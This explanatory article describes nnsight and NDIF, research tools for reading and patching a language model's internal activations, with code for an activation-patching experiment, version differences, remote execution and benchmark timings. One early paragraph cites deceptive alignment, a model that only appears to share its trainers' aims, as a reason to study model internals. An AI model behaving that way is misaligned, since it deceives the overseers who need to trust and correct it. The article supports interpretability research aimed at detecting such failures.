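# nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF): software and shared computing for studying the internals of AI models

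## Background: reading and changing what happens inside a model

nnsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing the values inside a neural network while the network runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service, with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), that runs the same code on language models too large for most researchers to host. A group around the computer scientist David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston develops both. They are tools for interpretability, the effort to understand what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. The branch they serve most directly is mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

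Safety is one reason to study a model's internals. Testing a model's answers shows only how it behaves in the situations the tester thought to try. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are inadequate against failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its trainers' aims. They also concede that nobody yet knows whether current methods for studying internals are good enough to detect such a failure.

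### Weights, modules and activations

A language model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B predicts the next piece of a text. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then performs a long series of calculations on the tokens using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers it learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion parameters. Meta lets people download them, so the model is called open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the parameters of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are called closed models.

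Researchers write most such models in PyTorch, a software library that divides a model into named components called modules. Llama-3.1-8B consists mainly of 32 layers in sequence. Each layer is a module that contains smaller modules: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, and a module's activations are the values it computes during that pass. For example, each layer outputs a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, called the hidden state at that position. At the end, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its top prediction.

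The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations exist only during a run, and the software normally discards most of them as soon as later modules no longer need them.

A person who uses a model through a chat window or a commercial API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The activations stay on the provider's machines. Secrecy is an obvious reason. Bau gave another in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024), saying that commercial operators build their systems for efficiency and that exposing the intermediate computations would get in the way. An open-weight model can therefore be as opaque as a closed one if somebody else is serving it. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and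 colleagues noted in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), the paper that introduced both tools, that vLLM and similar programs for serving models to many users then offered only input and output.

Researchers who want activations have therefore mostly run the models themselves. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research, but acknowledges that open-weight models can require substantial computing power and expertise. The computing power needed depends on the model's size. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics processor (GPU). Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that a model with 530 billion parameters needs a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines, before an experiment begins.

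### Hooks and activation patching

Barez and colleagues trace the practice of reading activations to 1991 work on the hidden states of a small recurrent network, and describe a wave of "probing" studies between 2016 and 2019. In a probing study, researchers train a small classifier on a layer's activations to see whether it can recover information such as the sentence's length or a word's grammatical category. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to deliberately change the activation, which is called an intervention, and observe the effect on the output.

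PyTorch's built-in tool for this is the hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a given module runs and that can read or replace the module's input or output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with the prompt "The truth is the". Their hook is attached to part of the MLP in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token, it sets three of that part's several thousand input values to 10, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

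In that example the researcher picks the new value by hand. Activation patching takes it from another run: one copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on a second prompt, to test what that activation contributes. (Usage varies. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) also counts zeroing an activation or adding noise to it as activation patching.)

The paper's demonstration uses two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Llama-3.1-8B normally completes the second with "Paris". The experiment replaces the hidden state at the last token of "Louvre" in the output of layer 5 (the sixth layer, since PyTorch counts from zero) with the hidden state at the last token of "Colosseum" from the same layer. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome".

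With plain PyTorch hooks, the heart of the experiment looks like this, with the variables renamed:

```python
def patch(module, inputs, output):
    states = output[0]
    states[1, louvre_pos] = states[0, colosseum_pos]

handle = lm.model.layers[5].register_forward_hook(patch)
result = lm(**both_prompts)
handle.remove()
```

Both prompts go through the model as a batch of two, Colosseum in row 0 and Louvre in row 1, so the state can be copied from one to the other in a single forward pass. In the 2024 code, a layer's output is a tuple whose first item holds the hidden states, so the code uses `output[0]`. The function `patch` overwrites one position in row 1. The next line attaches it to layer 5, and the one after runs the model. PyTorch calls `patch` when layer 5 finishes. The last line detaches the hook. It is easy to forget this line, and the patch would then stay in force in every later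 run. The rest of the script loads the model and tokenizer beforehand and prints the highest-scoring token for the Louvre row afterwards.

The printed code gives the wrong position for at least one token. It pads the shorter prompt on the left, so both rows end at the same place, and both prompts end in the same six words. The last token of the landmark's name must therefore have the same position in both rows, but the code uses 5 for the Colosseum and 6 for the Louvre. As a result, the script does not copy exactly what its caption describes. For anyone repeating the experiment, looking up the positions with the tokenizer is safer than typing them in.

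If the positions are right, the patched and unpatched runs use the same weights and the same words, and differ only in one hidden state in one layer. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that state caused the change. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that whatever information the model carries about the landmark at that point is enough to determine the city.

The result does not show where the model stores the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. Layer 5 may hold only something like "this is the Colosseum", with later layers supplying the city, or it may already hold the city. The patch would give "Rome" either way. Because the patch copies the entire state, it also doesn't show which of the 4,096 numbers matter. The example doesn't compare other layers or tokens, so it gives no evidence that this position is special. It also uses only one pair of prompts,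 and the script reports only the top token, not how much more likely "Rome" was than the alternatives. The paper prints the example to compare two ways of writing code, but a research claim would need the same patch over many prompts, layers and positions.

### Which models do researchers look inside?

The choice of model also matters. *MIB* tests interpretability methods on four open-weight models, from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1 8B, and warns that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. If so, a field that studies mostly small models could reach conclusions that don't hold for larger ones.

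Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure how far this was true. They started with the 411 works cited in an earlier survey of interpretability research. They excluded works from before 2019 and those without experiments on a model, such as surveys, tutorials, library reports and model cards. They also excluded papers that dealt only with closed models, custom-built models or networks other than transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models). That left 184 papers.

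For each paper, they noted the largest model it studied and looked up that model's score on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Where a model had no published score, they estimated one from models of similar size. Most of these models were relatives of BERT, an early language model from Google. The estimates make little difference, because models this small would score near the bottom anyway.

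Of the surveyed papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40%. Much better open-weight models were available by then, and a small number of papers used models that score 70% or more. The median released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

The exact ratios are uncertain. Counting only the largest model in each paper makes the models researchers study look larger than they typically are, which narrows the gap. But the released models come from a database of "notable" AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI, and notable models tend to be big, which probably widens it. All the papers come from one reference list, and the data end partway through 2024.

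A bigger problem is explaining the gap. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure are partly to blame, because researchers kept to small models even after capable ones could be downloaded. That is plausible, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise calls experiments on very large open models prohibitively expensive for most academic labs, though it gives no count to support this. But a tally of model sizes cannot show why researchers chose them. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of interpretability work on syntax, attributes BERT's popularity to its early availability, strong baseline performance and suitability for many questions. Similarly, a researcher who wants to build on earlier findings about GPT-2 Small has good reason to use the same model, even with free access to a computing cluster.

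Nobody appears to have repeated the count for interpretability as a whole. *The Grammar of Transformers* covers one part of the field up to July 2025. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results it collects, and four models, all from 2018 or 2019, account for 62%. Those shares pool all years, so they are little help in judging whether researchers' choices are changing, but the review does report a move towards a broader choice of models.

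*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the closest newer count, but it covers papers that test what language models can do in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Across 12,668 of these papers, the median paper's models were 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of testing, on a capability index where GPT-5 scores 150. The gap was widening by about four points a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and models scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not know why researchers picked the models they did. Their audit makes it plausible that academic work in general trails the frontier, but it cannot update the figures for interpretability.

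### Where nnsight and NDIF came from

nnsight is older than NDIF. In a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a member of the team presented it as a working library with a small staff, and asked whether the PyTorch or Llama developers at Meta would like to collaborate. The post already looked ahead to open models of 500 billion parameters, which would be "exorbitant and complex" for people to run on rented machines. A follow-up message brought the news that NSF had just funded a service based on nnsight.

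NSF announced the grant to Northeastern University (IIS-2408455) as worth $9 million. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a third-party copy of the federal award record, lists its term as 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. By August 2025 NSF had committed $6,191,643, up from $1,609,400 at the start. NSF was adding money in steps, so a total below $9 million does not necessarily mean the grant was cut. Bau leads the project with co-investigators Jonathan Bell, Carla Brodley, Arjun Guha and Byron Wallace, all at Northeastern. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois provides the computing capacity. NDIF lists Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, first author of the paper, as its principal software engineer.

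In a memo dated 4 July 2024, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) criticized closed models because outsiders cannot examine them and open models because nobody can recall them after release. A service that lets researchers probe a model without giving them its weights would be a middle option between closed and open release. Bau hoped that companies might one day offer their closed models this way. The NSF grant had the narrower aim of serving large open models, because the hardware and engineering needed to study models beyond about 100 billion parameters are out of reach for most academics.

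The preprint by Fiotto-Kaufman, Alexander Loftus and 18 co-authors followed the same month. They later revised it, using leaderboard scores last checked on 30 September 2024. The final version, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025), *NNsight and NDIF*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. It describes nnsight as it worked before version 0.5, when the developers replaced the way it runs a user's code.

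## Running the experiment with nnsight

With nnsight, the Louvre experiment needs no hook function. The researcher reads and changes activations with ordinary Python assignments. NDIF's *nnsight*, the package description for version 0.8.4 (November 2026), documents the current syntax, in which the experiment looks like this:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dispatch=True)
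layer = model.model.layers[5]

ending = " is located in the city of"
pos = -1 - len(model.tokenizer.tokenize(ending))

with model.trace("The Colosseum" + ending):
    rome_state = layer.output[:, pos].save()

with model.trace("The Louvre" + ending):
    layer.output[:, pos] = rome_state
    logits = model.output.logits.save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax(-1)))
```

If the paper's result holds at the last token of the landmark's name, the script prints "Rome".

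### Line by line

`TransformersModel` loads Llama-3.1-8B and its tokenizer from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models. It wraps every module in an object called an Envoy, which gives access to that module's inputs and outputs. The Envoys keep the original module names, so in `model.model.layers[5]` the first `model` is nnsight's wrapper and the second is Llama's own name for its stack of layers. `dispatch=True` loads the weights immediately. For networks from elsewhere, the simpler `NNsight` class wraps any PyTorch module in the same way.

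The next two lines find the token to patch. Because the prompts share an ending, the same position counted back from the end works for each. If each word is one token, `pos` is -7.

`model.trace(...)` opens a trace, the block in which the user writes what should happen during a forward pass. `layer.output` is a tensor (an array of numbers) with dimensions for prompt, token and hidden state. For a single prompt, its shape is 1 × the number of tokens × 4,096, and `[:, pos]` selects the 4,096 numbers for the landmark's last token. `.save()`, which is easy to forget, keeps these numbers after the block ends. Python discards any values from the block that aren't saved.

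In the second trace, the same expression is on the left of the equals sign, so it sets the value instead of reading it. Layer 6 and everything after it then compute with the Colosseum's state. The change lasts only for this trace, so you don't have to detach a hook afterwards.

Modules also have an `.input`. Each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so assigning to `model.model.layers[6].input[:, pos]` should have the same effect as the patch above. Before version 0.3.0, which NDIF's *Changelog* (2024) dates to 29 August 2024, `.input` held all of a module's arguments. It now holds only the first positional argument, and `.inputs` holds all of them.

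Saving a value does not copy it. If a script saves `layer.output` and then patches that tensor in place, the saved version changes too. To compare the original and patched values, the script has to save `layer.output.clone()` before patching.

Most tutorials online use older syntax. NDIF's *nnsight* description for version 0.6.2 differs from the 0.8.4 one in several places that affect this experiment or its obvious extensions:

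| | Version 0.6.2 | Version 0.8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Class for language models | `LanguageModel` | `TransformersModel` |
| Hidden states from a GPT-2 layer | `.output[0]` | `.output` |
| Tokens from a `generate` block | `model.generator.output` | `tracer.result` |
| Before taking a gradient | `hs.requires_grad_(True)` | no such line in the example |

The second row is the dangerous one because old code can still run without an error but give the wrong result. A GPT-2 layer used to return a tuple with the hidden states as its first item, and now it returns the hidden-state tensor itself. The line `layer.output[0][:] = 0` used to set the layer's output to zero for every prompt. It now does so only for the first prompt, because `[0]` on a tensor selects the first prompt in the batch. Attention blocks still return tuples in 0.8.4, so removing `[0]` everywhere would not work either. NDIF recommends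 printing the model or the module's source to see what it returns.

### The intervention graph, before version 0.5

The `with` block has looked much the same for years, but the way nnsight handles the code inside it has changed. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight recorded the operations in a trace to run later on real activations. `layer.output` returned a proxy, a stand-in for a value that did not exist yet. Slicing the proxy or adding to it produced another proxy, and nnsight recorded each operation as a node in a graph. The model ran only after the block ended. Hooks on its modules then fed real activations into the graph, carried out the recorded operations and put the results back.

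The outer structure of the code for an experiment took time to settle. In *nnsight*, an early package description, even an experiment with a single forward pass used a `generate` block, with an `invoke` block for the prompt inside it.

The paper defines the graph formally. It starts with the model's own calculation, C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, A is the set of operations (in nnsight, PyTorch modules), and E is the set of arrows between them. Every arrow runs from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. A user's edit is a small graph of the same kind, C' = (V', A', E'), and an intervention is that graph plus its connections to the model:

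I = {C', G, S}, where G ⊆ V × A' and S ⊆ V' × A

The arrows in G, called getters, lead from the model's values to the edit's operations, and those in S, called setters, lead from the edit's values back to the model's operations. The intervention graph is the union of all the C' in an experiment.

In the version of the Louvre experiment that runs both prompts as one batch, a getter connects the output of layer 5 to an operation that copies the Colosseum's state into the Louvre's row. A setter connects the result to layer 6, which uses it in place of the original output.

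The graph must not contain a cycle. For every getter (v, a') and setter (v', a), no path of arrows may lead from a back to v, or from v' back to a'. This means a later activation cannot change an earlier one in the same forward pass. For example, a user cannot copy a state from layer 20 into the output of layer 5, because the edited output would feed into layer 6 and on to layer 20, whose output the edit needs first.

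This rule must apply to each edit separately. If it applied to all of an experiment's getters and setters together, it would forbid patching layer 5 and then reading the model's answer, because the answer is downstream of the patch. The rule also doesn't limit copying between runs. The script above finishes the Colosseum run before it starts the Louvre run, so it could copy a layer-20 state from the first run into layer 5 of the second.

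nnsight could save a recorded graph as JSON, a common text format for data, and send it to another machine to run. NDIF originally received experiments this way. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrapped all 217 of PyTorch's fundamental tensor operations so that nnsight could record them. They say that any experiment written with standard hooks can also be written as a recorded graph.

Proxies have the disadvantage of holding no values while nnsight builds the graph, because the activations don't exist yet. An `if` statement that depends on an activation therefore can't choose a branch at that stage, and `print` can't show numbers. Before the run, nnsight could still catch some mistakes by using PyTorch's "fake tensors", which have a shape and a data type but no data.

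### The worker-thread design, since version 0.5

Version 0.5 removed the proxies. It came out no later than September 2025, since NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists 0.5.6 under 29 September. NDIF still asks people to cite the ICLR paper, even though the design has changed.

In the new design, as NDIF describes it, nnsight captures the source code of the block when Python reaches the `with` line, then leaves the block before any of it has run. It then runs the captured code in a separate worker thread, a sequence of instructions that can take turns with others inside one program. When that code reaches an `.output`, the thread waits. A PyTorch hook on the module supplies the value as soon as the model has computed it.

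In the script's second trace, the worker thread reaches `layer.output` and waits while the model runs layers 0 to 5 on the Louvre prompt. At the end of layer 5, PyTorch calls nnsight's hook, which passes the real tensor to the worker thread. The model then waits while the thread writes the Colosseum's state into the tensor and moves on to the next line. That line reads `model.output`, so the thread waits again while the model runs layers 6 to 31 with the altered state. The thread then gets the final output and saves the scores. The model and the user's code never run at the same time, so they cannot interfere with each other halfway through a calculation.

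nnsight uses the same hook as the plain PyTorch version, but attaches it for the researcher. The thread lets the researcher write code that would otherwise be split across several hooks as one continuous piece.

Because the thread holds real tensors, ordinary Python works on them. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, a manual written for AI coding assistants, gives the example of an `if` statement that sets the last layer's output to zero only when all the values in the first layer are below a threshold. `print` shows actual numbers. Loops work too, so patching each of the 32 layers in turn takes only a few more lines:

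```python
import nnsight

with model.trace("The Colosseum" + ending):
    rome_states = nnsight.save([])
    for i in range(32):
        rome_states.append(model.model.layers[i].output[:, pos])

for i in range(32):
    with model.trace("The Louvre" + ending):
        model.model.layers[i].output[:, pos] = rome_states[i]
        logits = model.output.logits.save()
    print(i, model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax(-1)))
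```

Patching the output of the last layer, layer 31, checks the script. Nothing after that layer moves information between tokens, so a patch at the landmark's position cannot affect the prediction at the end of the prompt. If the model still predicts "Rome", the script has a bug.

A fixed-length loop like this one would also have worked with the graph, since it only adds nodes. The new design matters when the number of repetitions, or the choice of what to patch, depends on the activations.

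Capturing the code takes time, and a trace inside a loop repeats the capture on every iteration. Version 0.5.13, from December 2025, added an optional setting that stores the captured source for reuse. NDIF says this significantly speeds up traces that run more than once, but gives no figures.

### What the new design costs

Code in a trace must use modules in the order in which the model runs them, because the thread can only wait for values the model has not yet produced. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* shows a trace that reads layer 2 and then layer 1, which fails even though neither line uses the other's result. By the time the thread reaches the second line, layer 1 has already run and its output is no longer available. The rule also applies within a layer. In layer 0, code must use the attention block before the MLP, and both before the layer's output.

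The graph had no such restriction. Reading layer 2 before layer 1 creates no cycle, and nnsight could sort the operations because it saw them all before the model started. Users who moved to 0.5 lost some freedom in how they arrange their code but could write ordinary Python. That seems a good trade for most experiments, since forward order is usually the natural order to write in. In 0.6.2, breaking the rule raises an `OutOfOrderError`. The rule still holds in 0.8.4, where NDIF tells users to write interventions in the order they happen.

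The Colosseum run needs only the first six of Llama's 32 layers, so calling `tracer.stop()` after the `.save()` line saves time by skipping the rest. The trace must then begin with `with model.trace(...) as tracer:`. NDIF says stopping early usually makes a run two to five times faster.

Sharing values between prompts in the same forward pass is more awkward. nnsight can combine several prompts in one batch, with an `invoke` block for each. Every invoke sees only its own rows and has its own worker thread. This is how the patching experiment looks as a single pass:

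```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)
    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum" + ending):
        rome_state = layer.output[:, pos]
        barrier()
    with tracer.invoke("The Louvre" + ending):
        barrier()
        layer.output[:, pos] = rome_state
        logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The barrier makes the Louvre thread wait until the Colosseum thread has its value. NDIF warns that without it, the script stops with a `NameError`. Python evaluates the right-hand side of an assignment first, so the Louvre thread would look up `rome_state` before the model had reached layer 5 for either prompt. The guide's rule is to use a barrier whenever two invokes access the same module and share a value from it, as they nearly always do in activation patching.

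The documentation is inconsistent here. In an example in the 0.6.2 package description, one invoke reads the model's token embeddings (the vectors that go into the first layer) and the next invoke overwrites its own embeddings with them. Both use the same module without a barrier, so by the guide's rule the example should fail. The 0.8.4 description doesn't mention barriers, and its invokes never share values, so it is unclear whether the requirement has changed.

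Running two separate traces avoids the question but requires a second forward pass. Passing both prompts to one invoke as a list also avoids it, because a single thread then handles both rows, as in the plain PyTorch version. In any shared batch, counting positions from the end is correct only if the padding is on the left.

Another trap arises in text generation, where the model runs once for each new token. `tracer.iter[:]` loops over all of these steps but can't detect which one is the last. When the model stops, the thread is still waiting for the next step, so the code after the loop never runs. nnsight gives only a warning, and the error tends to come later, when the script tries to use a variable that the skipped code should have created.

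The limit remains in 0.8.4, whose example uses `tracer.iter[:5]` with a comment recommending a bounded range. By the same logic, a bound of five should help only if the model generates five tokens, and it can stop earlier. In 0.6.2, NDIF suggested a different fix, putting the remaining code in a second, empty `invoke`, which runs in its own thread and covers the whole batch. An empty `invoke` can also read modules out of order.

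### Gradients, `.source`, `scan` and `edit`

A patch tests one replacement at a time, but a single backward pass computes gradients for every token position in a layer. A gradient gives the rate at which an output, such as the score for "Paris", would change with each number in an activation. It describes small changes, though, and swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum may not be a small one. In nnsight the user reads the activation during the forward pass, then opens a second block with `with score.backward():` and saves the activation's `.grad` inside it. The guide says to collect all the `.output` values before the backward block and to read gradients from the last layer to the first, the order in which PyTorch computes them.

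Some values are computed inside a module's code and are not the input or output of any module. In an attention block, these include the weights that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. `.source` rewrites the module's forward method so that nnsight can attach to the individual operations in it. Printing `model.transformer.h[0].attn.source` for GPT-2 lists the operations under names such as `attention_interface_0`, and each operation has an `.output`, as a module does. The names come from the model's source code, so a script that relies on them may break when that code changes.

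`model.scan(...)` goes through a trace with fake tensors. It returns shapes without running the full model and catches mistakes such as an index that is too large. In the graph design, nnsight could do this kind of check while building the graph.

`model.edit()` returns an edited version of the model that applies an intervention in every later trace, and leaves the original unchanged. With `inplace=True`, the intervention applies to the original too until the user calls `clear_edits()`, which brings back the risk of forgetting to remove it, as with a hook.

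## Running the same experiment on NDIF

Llama-3.1-8B fits on one good GPU, so many researchers can run the Louvre experiment on their own machine. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the 405-billion version about 810. NDIF exists for models of that size. The script needs an API key, `remote=True` on each trace, and no `dispatch=True`. In the syntax that NDIF documents for nnsight 0.8.4, it looks like this:

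```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

CONFIG.set_default_api_key("paste your key here")
name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B"
model = TransformersModel(name)
layer = model.model.layers[5]

ending = " is located in the city of"
pos = -1 - len(model.tokenizer.tokenize(ending))

with model.trace("The Colosseum" + ending, remote=True):
    rome_state = layer.output[:, pos].save()

with model.trace("The Louvre" + ending, remote=True):
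    layer.output[:, pos] = rome_state
    answer = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(answer))
```

To use a larger Llama, the researcher changes the model's name, but then needs to check the result again. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers instead of 32, so layer 5 is a different point in its computation.

### What travels to the server and back

Without `dispatch=True`, nnsight downloads the model's configuration and tokenizer but not its weights. It builds the model on PyTorch's "meta" device, where each parameter has a shape and a data type but no values. This copy takes up almost no memory but has all the module names, so the researcher can write `model.model.layers[5]` on a laptop, and can count tokens there with the tokenizer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this step also acts as an access check, because the configuration comes from Hugging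 Face, where a model's developer decides who may download it.

At the end of each trace, nnsight sends the experiment to NDIF and waits for the result. The user sees status messages as the server checks the key, puts the request in the model's queue, passes it to the GPUs and runs it. Output from `print` inside the trace comes back as log messages. With `blocking=False`, the script continues without waiting and can fetch the result later.

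The server returns only saved values. A common mistake, according to NDIF, is to create a list before the trace and append to it inside. The server appends to its own copy, so the local list stays empty. Users have to create and save the list inside the trace.

On NDIF, `.save()` determines how much data the user has to download, whereas locally it adds almost no overhead. The local script saved a score for every vocabulary token at each position in the prompt. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt gives about 1.3 million scores, or 2.5 megabytes at 16 bits each. The remote script picks the top token on the server, so the user downloads a single number.

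### Sessions

The script above makes two requests and so may wait in the queue twice. It also downloads `rome_state` after the first request, only to upload it again with the second. A session bundles the traces into one request:

```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The Colosseum" + ending):
        rome_state = layer.output[:, pos]

    with model.trace("The Louvre" + ending):
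        layer.output[:, pos] = rome_state
        answer = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
```

`remote=True` now goes on the session and not on the traces. `rome_state` stays on the server, so it no longer needs `.save()`.

For this patch, the waiting matters much more than the amount of data, since 4,096 numbers take up only 8 kilobytes. Patching all 32 layers in turn takes one Colosseum run and 32 Louvre runs, which would be 33 separate requests without a session. Ordinary Python loops work inside a session, so the researcher can send the whole sweep as one request. The model still runs 33 times, but the researcher avoids 32 trips to the server and 32 waits in the queue.

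### Running a model that is split across GPUs

A 405-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the server has to split it across several while letting users write code as if it were whole. In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, each GPU held a slice of the model's weights, which is called tensor parallelism. A front-end server queued the request and passed it to the first GPU process in the model's group, which forwarded it to the others. Every process received the full intervention graph.

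In that system, the output of layer 5 could be split across several GPUs. When the experiment needed it, NDIF gathered the pieces into a complete tensor, applied the patch and split the result again before layer 6 ran. At the end, the first process put the saved values in a store and notified the user's computer, which downloaded them.

The broad outline is the same in version 0.1.3 of the server, from November 2026. NDIF describes one service that accepts and queues requests and another, on the GPU machines, that loads models and runs the traces. The main difference is that users now send their own Python code instead of a graph.

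### Is NDIF faster than your own machine?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from a standard test, in which the model has to work out who receives something. They ran it with nnsight on a node (one machine in a cluster) with four H100 GPUs, and again through NDIF. Most of the models came from OPT, a family released by Meta in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These are some of their timings in seconds, with the break-even point worked out from them:

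| Model | Loading, own node | Loading, NDIF | One run, own node | One run, NDIF | Own node ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 5th run |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 28th run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 9th run |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 | 114th run |

NDIF saves the loading time because the model is already in memory, but each run takes longer because the request and result have to cross a network. For OPT-66B, NDIF saves 23.27 seconds at the start and adds 0.85 seconds to every run, so the saving is used up after about 27 runs. The break-even point for Llama-3.1-70B is much less certain because it depends on a difference of 0.38 seconds per run, and the reported spread in the timings is about a third of that. The true break-even could easily be 85 runs or 170.

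The paper misleadingly credits remote execution with "runtime improvements for models with 3 billion parameters and more". In its table of OPT timings, a run takes longer on NDIF at all eight model sizes. NDIF is faster only when loading time is included, and then it is already faster for a single run at 1.3 billion parameters, taking 1.04 seconds compared with 1.31 without it.

NDIF is faster for someone who loads a model, tries one thing and stops. Someone who patches every layer and position over hundreds of prompts would finish sooner on their own node, if they have one. Most of NDIF's intended users don't have four H100s, so without NDIF they couldn't do the run at all. On NDIF it takes 2.7 seconds.

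These break-even points also assume one request per run and no queue. A session would move them later by spreading the communication overhead over many runs, while a queue would move them earlier.

### What happens when many people use it?

The paper includes a load test with 1 to 100 simulated users, all sending requests to one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Each request contained the word "hello" up to 24 times and saved the output of one randomly chosen layer. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and response times became more variable.

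Both results follow from how NDIF shared the model: it ran one user's request at a time, with a separate forward pass for each. If 100 requests arrive together, the first has no wait and the last waits for 99 others. The typical wait and the gap between the shortest and longest waits therefore both grow with the number of users.

The requests in this test were about as light as requests can be. A session that patches 32 layers or trains a probe occupies the model for much longer, and later requests have to wait. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to combine several users' prompts in one batch, so that one forward pass could serve them all. That should help with many small requests, because a GPU can often process a larger batch in little extra time, but it would help less with long ones.

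### Why moving the code beats moving the activations

Petals, an earlier project, also lets people use models they can't host. Each volunteer's machine loads some of a model's layers, and a user's prompt passes from one machine to the next. Petals can return the hidden states at a chosen layer, but it doesn't run users' code on the volunteers' machines. To patch a state, the user has to download it, change it and upload it before the run can continue.

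Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two by running private copies of each on a server with one GPU, over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems performed about equally well in ordinary use, without interventions, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching.

The difference comes from how much data each system sends over the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's hidden states for 32 prompts of 20 tokens come to about 5 megabytes at 16 bits, which takes nearly a tenth of a second to move each way on that network. Petals has to move them both ways at every layer the user wants to change. In the test, NDIF made the change on the server and returned only a score for each prompt.

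The comparison was fair to Petals in ordinary use because NDIF also returned the final hidden states, although it could have sent only the next token. Everything ran on one server, so Petals also avoided the delays between volunteers' computers. But NDIF's advantage depends on the user requesting little data. A researcher who needs the activations, for example to train a probe on their own computer, has to download them from either system.

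### Is it safe to share one model?

NDIF is affordable because its users share a loaded model, an arrangement called co-tenancy. On an ordinary research cluster, a scientist reserves whole machines and loads a private copy of the model, which sits idle while they think about the results. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes requests that may last only a fraction of a second, so reserving a machine for them would be very wasteful.

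But sharing means one person's experiment runs next to everyone else's. One user's patch must not carry over into the next user's run, and a careless or hostile user must not be able to damage the service.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote that users can safely share a model on NDIF, and contrasted it with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system for inspecting large models. By their account, Garçon lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, so sharing one copy would be unsafe and each user needs their own, which is expensive. NDIF instead received graphs of recorded operations. Each graph applied only to the run it came with, and users worked with a copy of the parameters and could not access the originals.

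That argument no longer applies to nnsight, because version 0.5, which NDIF (2025) announced as a prerelease in June 2025, runs users' own code. This change made NDIF much more like Garçon. The server can no longer rely on requests being limited in form, so it has to isolate users by other means.

According to NDIF's description of the server, code from a trusted request currently runs in the same process as the model. For an untrusted request, the server can start a separate process if its operator has enabled that setting. NDIF calls this "process separation, not a security boundary". It can keep one user's crash or stray variable from affecting another's work, but operators should not rely on it to stop a determined attacker. By default, a private server with no login system treats requests as trusted unless they specify otherwise, and NDIF tells operators to set up authentication before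 giving anyone else access.

This description covers the software, which anyone can install. It leaves out which setting the public service uses and what other protections it has, so we can't tell from it how safe the public service is. It does show that the reason given in 2025 no longer applies. The risk is limited for open-weight models because their weights are already public, but the server and other users' experiments still need protection.

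### The service in 2026

NDIF runs on Delta, a computing cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each, 32 GPUs in all. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an A40 has 48.

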